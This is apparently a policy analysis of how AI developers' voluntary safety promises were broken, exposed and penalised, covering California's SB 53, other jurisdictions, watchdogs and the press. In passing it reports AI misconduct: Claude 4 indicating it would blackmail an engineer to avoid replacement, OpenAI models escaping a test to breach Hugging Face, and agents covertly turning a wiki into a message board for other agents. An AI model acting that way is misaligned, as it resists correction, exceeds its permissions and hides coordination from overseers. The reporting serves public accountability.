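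SB 53 might not have covered OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1. The company has not said whether the model passed the law's computing threshold. If it did, OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would not matter.

Wiener argued more from incentives than from particular lapses. His office said in a press release on the California State Senate website that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. In an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he said that "we should not trust" the industry to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments. He added that he was not casting aspersions on anyone, because "this is capitalism".

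The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the final committee analysis of the bill, also does not name companies that broke promises. It notes that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" and repeats the expert group's comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer. Most of its examples of danger are experiments in which models behaved badly, such as one where Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

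Most usefully, the experts pointed out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* presented this as the main improvement over voluntary commitments. It also noted that SB 53 left out the liability for catastrophic harm that SB 1047 would have imposed.

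### What opponents got removed

SB 53 was already much weaker than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it again to answer its opponents. The committee's analysis lists these changes, among others:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
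| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |

Removing contractors matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. A contractor who finds that a company skipped a promised safeguard has no protection under this law.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes. They complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also argued that existing law protected whistleblowers. This argument is unconvincing because that law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

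Their best argument was that a small company can build a dangerous model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown how much a relatively small team could do, and the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size. A revenue test spares start-ups much paperwork, but it also exempts them from following a framework, however capable their models are.

OpenAI made the opposite argument about small companies. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking for fewer state-level requirements, arguing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described this as lobbying against SB 53. Jason Kwon claimed that OpenAI only wanted to harmonise the bill with other standards. The final law gives his claim some support, since it allows California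 to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard.

Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that, without a law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Five months after SB 53 became law, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development, which lends some support to its argument.

Newsom signed the softened bill in September 2025. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a bill that Newsom would sign. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Three months later, The Midas Project found its evidence against OpenAI in a published system card.

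### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The June version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it protected contractors. The final act lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million, and its wording is much closer to SB 53's.

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. The fund had more than $100 million to spend on elections nationwide, a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

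Illinois restored the independent audit that California had removed, which answers the complaint that nobody checks whether a developer follows its framework.

Opponents of state laws have also tried to get the federal government to override them, which is known as federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft Senate bill of September 2026 would override them.

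The case for a single national standard is reasonable, because fifty sets of rules could cost developers a lot without making anyone safer. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal regulation to a "patchwork". But the public would be worse off if Congress pre-empted enforceable state duties and replaced them with new voluntary commitments.

Supporters of state laws used the summer's failures to argue for binding rules. Two months after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. The groups complained that neither legislators nor the public could tell whether companies were following "even their own commitments to security and safety". They asked Congress to adopt mandatory standards, require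 independent audits, and preserve states' right to go further. Public Citizen likewise argued that the Hugging Face attack showed existing voluntary commitments were not enough by themselves.

Both groups had wanted binding rules before the attack, which gave them a better example to cite. It also shows that models can escape from a test even at a company that is trying to follow its own policy, which a broken promise would not show.

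### OpenAI's call for a stricter SB 53

OpenAI's position changed more. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack, the company called for California to strengthen the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

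These proposals address a real gap, because SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI even to report the attack. They would also have burdened OpenAI less than its rivals, which would have had to adopt safeguards that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI said these new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and committees could create a "moat" protecting established developers, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. His criticism is strongest if California extends the rules to smaller developers, since most duties in SB 53 apply only to large ones.

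OpenAI made the request when California's legislature had only ten days left to pass bills that year, so the company could present itself as a supporter of regulation with little chance of facing new rules before 2027. The proposal may still have been sincere, and legislators can test that by putting it in a bill.

### Britain's international route

British MPs also questioned voluntary commitments after the attack. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether such commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked for an answer by 18 September, but none has become public. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

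By then the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, had called for an AI bill and a single regulator with the power to enforce it. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) concentrates on people's rights when AI affects decisions about them and on redress when something goes wrong. Broken pledges had little to do with its reasons. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI, and that the government would not support the ban but was considering narrower measures.

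The November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more relevant to the disputes over safety promises. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports and stop a release. If Parliament filled these gaps, UK AISI could check whether a developer had kept a promise without needing the developer's permission.

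The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 30 November, he told MPs about a letter from UK AISI warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

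He has a point, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British law. But a country can regulate what foreign companies sell there, as the EU does, and Google DeepMind is based in London. International agreement may also take a long time. In September, Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

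### The EU's unused powers

The European Commission already has the powers that Britain is still discussing. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but as far as is publicly known, it had not fined any or opened a formal case under those rules by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case.

The Commission also can't yet use the AI Act against two of the best-known lapses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both came out before August 2025, and models that were on the EU market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

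## Who brought the shortfalls to light

No public body was responsible for checking whether companies kept their White House or Seoul commitments, so that fell to whoever had evidence of a shortfall and a reason to publish it. The table shows who published the evidence in each of the nine cases. Its last column gives the number of days from the first public report to the company's first known public answer on that point.

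| Case | First to make it public | Evidence | Days until the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Fortune, four days after a departing employee complained about compute | Anonymous interviews | 71 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Vox | Leaked contracts | 1 |
| OpenAI's security flaws | A former employee, before the Senate | First-hand testimony | No answer known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reporters at TechCrunch and Fortune | Public pledges and a missing model card | 0; Google replied in the first stories |
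| xAI's framework deadline | The Midas Project | xAI's own dated draft | No statement known; the framework came 99 days later |
| OpenAI's founding mission | Musk, a co-founder, by suing | Emails, and later private notes | Answered in court |
| ChatGPT's safety claims | Florida's attorney general | Advertisements, families' lawsuits, press reports | Answered in court |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | A system card and OpenAI's framework | 0; OpenAI replied in Fortune's story |
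| The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, the injured company | Incident report | 5 |

### Reporters who discover and reporters who publicise

Most people heard of these cases through the press, but reporters were the first to reveal the lapse in only three of the nine cases in the table, though that is more than any other group. Two of those three stories depended on people inside OpenAI, who talked to Fortune or gave Vox their exit papers. Including the Senate testimony and Musk's emails, insiders supplied the crucial evidence in four cases.

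Nolan and Kahn reported the Gemini story without a leak. They compared Google's pledges with what it had published, then asked Google whether British or American government testers had seen the model. Google's failure to answer became a separate complaint.

In other cases, reporters passed on someone else's discovery. Wiggers credited The Midas Project with spotting xAI's missed deadline. The same group supplied the findings behind Nolan's article on GPT-5.3-Codex and Forlini's on the missing risk tiers. The reporters still added something valuable, because OpenAI gave Fortune a statement for both stories, and a small watchdog can't count on getting one.

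The two kinds of reporting sometimes overlap. On 4 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed that OpenAI's agents had turned a website into a bulletin board for other agents. Reuters relied on both outside research published that day and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers found more than 15,000 edits from May and June on the site, a programming wiki called DseWiki. Nobody had detected the edits until late August.

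Journalism also contributed to cases it did not start. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings", and the state took many of its facts from the press.

However, publicity alone did not always get an answer. OpenAI ignored Fortune's questions about its 20% computing pledge and addressed the figure only after five senators asked about it. A quick reply may also have little substance. Google's first reply to Fortune was only a promise to publish the missing model card.

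### What the injured company could establish

Hugging Face found the attack on its systems itself, without help from a reporter or a watchdog. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that scans its security records for unusual patterns alerted the company. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers.

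That analysis showed how the intruder got in, but not whose model it was. Ten days after the start of the weekend of the attack, OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relayed a report that Hugging Face itself was not told until then. If OpenAI had said nothing, the public might still think unknown criminals were responsible.

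OpenAI's accounts of how it found out about the breach are hard to reconcile. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the models' anomalous activity and said that it and Hugging Face then "connected", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). But the California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The accounts could both be true if OpenAI's staff had seen odd behaviour without realising that the models had escaped. Even so, anyone who read only the July announcement would have thought OpenAI's monitoring worked better than it did.

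### How watchdogs detect a breach

The Midas Project works mostly from public documents. Its director, Tyler Johnston, applies tactics from animal-rights campaigns against companies, as he discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*. For its February 2025 report, The Midas Project rated each signatory of the Seoul commitments separately. Along with its criticism, the report gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing risks such as biological weapons. The group now also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records apparent violations and changes to companies' safety policies.

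Gallagher's examples show how the comparison works:

1. Find a promise with a trigger, such as "if a model reaches this level, we will apply these safeguards".
2. Look in later documents for evidence that the trigger has occurred.
3. Look for the promised action, or for an admission that the company did not take it.
4. Ask the company to explain any gap, and check its answer against what it publishes next.

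OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card contains both the trigger and the admission. The trigger, a High rating, is in the introduction, while Gallagher found the admission on page 29, which few customers reach.

The fourth step mattered in the dispute over Google's Deep Think upgrade because Google mentioned additional tests only when The Midas Project asked a second time.

Watchdogs also compare successive versions of a policy, which reveals retreats from commitments more often than breaches of them. In July 2026 Axios reported that expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The criticism is fair, but a company that openly changes a voluntary promise before the event that would trigger it has not necessarily broken it.

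Some promises leave no public documents to compare:

- **Resources.** OpenAI never published figures for its computing pledge.
- **Security.** Only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could have seen the flaws that William Saunders described to the Senate.
- **Timing of tests.** The date on a model card shows when the company published its results, not when it finished testing.
- **Pausing.** Nobody can tell whether a company would really halt development until a model reaches the limit, and the company usually decides whether it has.

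Checking promises like these takes a leak, a court order or an inspector inside the company. Musk's lawsuit revealed private notes that no watchdog could have obtained. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of the new evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

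On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a limited form of inspection, in which staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had earlier promised outside researchers access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. The assessors may still learn things that aren't in any system card, but the public will benefit only if the assessors are free to report what they learn.

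Watchdogs have also made mistakes. Gallagher says xAI published its final framework six months after the company's own deadline, but that deadline was in May 2025 and the framework appeared in August. The framework came roughly six months after the Seoul deadline, which was in February.

They are also campaigners, which can affect their judgement. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, checks the company's conduct against its 2025 agreement with California. On 9 September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI filled the promised second nonprofit-only seat by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The website still says this happened "at the last minute".

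A more general problem is that watchdogs can use this method only on companies that make specific promises and publish detailed reports, because it depends on comparing the two.

### Weaknesses of press scrutiny

Reporters who rely on leaks need employees who are willing to take risks. OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged former staff from talking, and the company subpoenaed The Midas Project's communications with journalists. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 may also make employees more careful about whom they talk to, whether or not it was justified. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), notes that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that he had lost OpenAI's trust by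 "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. Koch, Turner and Scorah support whistleblowers, so their account is not neutral.

Anonymous sources create a problem for readers as well. Nobody who read Fortune's computing story could question its sources or see any compute records.

Publishers also have financial interests in the companies they cover. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. Vox Media agreed to license its content to OpenAI on 29 May 2024, twelve days after its site Vox exposed the exit agreements. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and WIRED, signed a similar deal that August.

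A publisher that licenses its content to an AI developer might go easy on that developer, and one that is suing a developer might be too eager to find fault. The published stories show little sign of leniency. The Verge, another Vox Media site, reported the nonprofits' complaints about OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, and The New Yorker published the lowest estimate of the safety team's compute. These examples offer limited reassurance, because readers don't see the stories that editors turn down.

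Press attention also fades quickly. Nolan reported the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation on 10 February 2026. Fortune (2026) brought it up again on 25 July, after the Hugging Face attack raised new questions about the same safeguard. By then OpenAI had released several more capable models. Reporters need a reason to return to an unresolved dispute, while a watchdog can keep it on a dashboard indefinitely.

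Reporters working quickly also get details wrong. Three articles about Google's and xAI's promises gave the wrong date for the Seoul summit. The error is small, but readers need the right date to work out when a promise was due.

Fortune added a note to its GPT-5.3-Codex story on the day of publication, listing three changes. The magazine had moved OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law higher in the story, rewritten the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, and clarified that OpenAI meant the passage in its system card to explain ambiguous wording in the framework.

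Fortune labelled the note an update and withdrew none of its facts, so the update doesn't show that the accusation was false. Fortune changed the emphasis and context, which matter a lot when the dispute is about how to read one clause. People who saw only the first version may have thought the breach was better established than it was. Fortune did tell later readers what it had changed.

### The breaches nobody exposed

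All these comparisons leave out breaches that nobody noticed or reported, so they can't show what proportion of broken promises become public. They may not show which company behaves worst either. Seven of the nine cases mainly concern OpenAI, which may have broken more promises than its rivals. But its breaches may also be more likely to come to light, because it has many outspoken former employees, a famous product and a long record of published commitments.

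Fewer people may now be able to notice shortfalls. Harris (2024) told the Senate that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in two years and that secrecy had increased.

Developers sometimes report problems themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

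California's lawsuit gives a rare indication of how much can go undisclosed. Xinhua reported that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. The public learned of the larger number only because a state with subpoena power was already investigating. A loss of control does not necessarily break a safety commitment, however.

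## What the companies paid and whether they changed

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have imposed a formal penalty on an AI developer for breaking a safety promise as such, either before or after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers can also lose investment, customers or staff over a broken promise, but those losses are much harder to measure.

### Penalties in the nine cases

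| Case | Up to 31 December 2025 | 1 January to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Nothing | No case of its own; states cite it in open suits over ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Complaint to the SEC, no known action | Nothing known |
| OpenAI's security flaws | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI's framework deadline | Nothing | Nothing |
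| OpenAI's founding mission | Agreement with California, no fine; Musk's suit open | Musk's claims dismissed as too late; he said he would appeal |
| ChatGPT's safety claims | FTC information orders; families' suits open | Open suits by at least eleven states and British Columbia |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not yet released | No known proceeding |
| The Hugging Face attack | Had not happened | Open suits by California and non-profits; open FTC and Alabama investigations |

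SB 53 has made little difference to these results so far. It could apply to the last two cases, but California is not known to have sued under it in either. The only known settlement over chatbot harm is between Character Technologies and several families who sued over harm to their children.

Governments did take binding action for other reasons. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because of the sexualised images it generated, and the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models because of what the models might be able to do.

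SpaceX, which owns xAI, has reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary. This estimate of future losses is the largest sum connected with any of these companies' failures. The summary links the reserve to Grok's images, but SpaceX may need some of the money for unrelated lawsuits. A tenth of the reserve would still be 50 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

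### Valuations and share offerings

OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Vox revealed its exit agreements in May 2024. Two years later, on the day Musk lost his case, AP put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Days later, New York subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 attorneys general. Stan described the subpoena as a material legal risk to the offering.

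Anthropic's value rose even faster. It was around $4 billion in September 2023, when the company first promised to pause development if its models outpaced its safeguards, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. On 1 June, it announced its own confidential filing (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, a note for the research firm PitchBook discussed what the company would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion (Rolfes, 2026).

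These figures don't prove that the controversies had no financial cost. Investors were paying more for AI developers in general, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth without the accusations. If the accusations had lowered its value by 1%, the loss would be roughly $8.5 billion, thousands of times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, but the company's valuation would still have risen more than tenfold.

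A private company's valuation also usually comes from a deal with the investors who chose to buy, so anyone who stayed away because of a scandal had no direct part in setting the price. A higher valuation could even partly reflect the benefits of the alleged breach, because any computing power that OpenAI withheld from its safety team was available for its products. OpenAI also lost safety researchers, but no investor has published an estimate of their value to the company.

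OpenAI has since delayed its share offering. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company was prioritising safety. If that was the main reason, the delay may be the most expensive safety decision any developer has made.

The delay has a good rival explanation, however. When OpenAI was still only leaning towards it, The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that the company's advisers were worried about volatile technology shares and SpaceX's weak performance since its own record offering. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, which appeared to be the main reason for waiting. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, fell 13% in a day on the news. SoftBank had been hoping for a quick return from the offering, so the fall is not evidence that investors were punishing OpenAI for its safety record.

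### Warnings to investors

A company selling shares to the American public must describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Two developers' filings contain warnings related to the disputes over safety.

SpaceX told investors in its IPO filing that inquiries into Grok's sexualised images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX also warned of "user or advertiser backlash" in a passage about Grok's "spicy" modes, quoted by PC Gamer. SOC Investment Group still complained that the filing left out too much, including Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

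*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. The company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

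That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The US government has punished Anthropic for keeping these limits, but it has not punished any developer for breaking a safety promise.

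Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of actual losses. Lawyers include them partly to protect the company if something goes wrong, and the warnings often cover events nobody expects. A missing warning doesn't prove much either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies made a revision specific to what had happened after only 1% of the incidents.

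The gap was widest for harm to the public. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to areas such as the information ecosystem or democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models for most of the classification, and their checks showed close agreement with a human coder. They conclude that companies use filings to disclose risks to themselves, and that authorities could get them to disclose other harms by holding them accountable for those harms.

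### A boycott with measured effects

The best-measured customer boycott was over a military contract. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work, effectively replacing Anthropic. Several measures moved sharply on Saturday 28 February:

- US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower data in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9%.
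- ChatGPT's downloads fell 13%, while Claude's US downloads rose 51% and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, as The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reported.
- One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store increased by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, but without the usual number of deletions, readers can't tell how many users OpenAI lost. Deleting the app doesn't necessarily cancel a subscription, and some of these people may have reinstalled it later. The figures show that customers can react quickly to a company's conduct, but not how much money OpenAI lost.

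Anthropic attracted these customers the same month it dropped its promise to pause. No one is known to have measured a similar boycott over that decision or any of the nine cases. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are easy to understand, while few ChatGPT users would notice a safeguard missing from a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### What share prices can show

Researchers often use an event study to estimate the cost of an incident. They use the movement of the whole market to predict the change in a company's share price, then subtract that prediction from the actual change. The difference is called the abnormal return. If the predicted change was a fall of 1% and the shares fell 3%, the abnormal return is minus 2 percentage points. Researchers add the abnormal returns for several days to estimate the total effect.

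Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21%, but it covers only five American firms, so unrelated bad news at one of them could change the average a great deal.

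Research on ordinary cyber incidents is another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers incidents from 2012 to 2022 and reports no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for increased share volatility around an incident and for different companies' shares moving together. Without such corrections, an uncertain effect can look reliable.

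Investors may also account for a risk before anything goes wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed its AI risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about AI risks earn different returns. Among the kinds of risk it covers, only misinformation was consistently related to returns.

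None of these studies measures the cost of breaking a safety promise. OpenAI, the main company in seven of the nine cases, has no publicly traded shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, does, but it is so large that the effect of publishing one model card late would probably be indistinguishable from normal daily changes in its share price.

### Four tests of changed conduct

Companies often change their policies for reasons unrelated to their critics. Four tests help to judge whether criticism made a real difference:

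1. The company changed its conduct soon after the criticism.
2. The company or a document links the change to the criticism.
3. The change lasted through later releases or, for staff terms and governance, remained in place.
4. The change cost the company something, such as money, time or freedom of action.

| Case | Change | Soon after? | Link? | Lasted? | Cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Restated the 20% in looser terms | Yes | Yes, in its reply to senators | Outsiders can't check | Outsiders can't check |
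| OpenAI's exit agreements | Dropped the non-disparagement clause and released most former staff | Yes, in six days | Yes, Altman's apology | No known return of the clause | Yes, a threat it could use against critics |
| OpenAI's security flaws | None known | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same-day card and earlier government testing for Gemini 3 | Yes, within three months of the letter | No | Disputed since February 2026 | Little |
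| xAI's framework deadline | Final framework, then more punctual documents | After about three months | No | Mostly | Little |
| OpenAI's founding mission | Kept nonprofit control and agreed safety terms | Yes | Yes, OpenAI cited its talks with attorneys general | Yes, so far | Yes, limits on its restructuring |
| ChatGPT's safety claims | Parental controls, age estimates and a version for teenagers | Yes, for the controls | Unclear | Yes, with later additions | Some |
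| GPT-5.3-Codex | None known before the Hugging Face attack | No | No | No | No |
| The Hugging Face attack | More isolated tests and more monitoring | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

Only the changes to OpenAI's exit agreements and to its restructuring pass all four tests. In both cases, OpenAI needed the cooperation of the people who objected.

Further evidence on the treatment of staff is mixed. When the Future of Life Institute assessed nine developers in mid-2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblower policy. But the institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy, citing the disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive. They also criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so the whole industry had not given up such terms after OpenAI's experience.

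The test for a documented link is hard for companies facing lawsuits to meet. If OpenAI wrote that it had added parental controls because of a teenager's death, a plaintiff could try to use the statement against it. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuits had no influence. Google also had little to gain by admitting that 63 politicians had been right.

SB 53 may explain the better documentation from Google and xAI just as well as criticism does, and the law gives them a reason to keep publishing after their critics lose interest. Neither company has a perfect record since the law took effect, given the questions about Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4.5.

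OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack clearly passes three tests: the company described its new safeguards as a response to the attack, acknowledged delays to its research, and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety results. It is less certain that the improvement will last. Boone reported that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI published research in November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The safeguards may therefore need to keep improving just to stay as effective as they are now.

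### The retreat from promises to pause

The same companies have weakened some of their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The reviewers described the changes as follows:

- **Anthropic** replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
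- **OpenAI** left itself room in its Preparedness Framework to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.
- **Google DeepMind** effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- **Meta** also retreated from its pause commitments.

The companies mainly cite competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company no longer saw sense in making such commitments alone. This argument is serious, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But the companies knew they had competitors when they made the promises, and a pledge that applies only if rivals agree offers little protection when companies are competing.

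The institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, though not all of them graded every subject. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a developer can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new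 versions of a framework.

Anthropic still ranked first, with the same overall grade of C+ as in the previous edition, even though it had dropped its pause pledge between the two. The grading system covers so many subjects that a company can withdraw its most demanding promise and remain in first place.

The companies have given themselves more freedom to continue, but none has announced that it will release a model it considers unsafe. The Future of Life Institute quotes another reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI later halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which also shows that a company can stop a release without a binding promise.

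Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the institute found that these proposals would require several well-funded developers, including American and Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause.

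Axios said the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. SB 53 was already in force by then, but it does little to prevent this because it lets companies loosen their frameworks.

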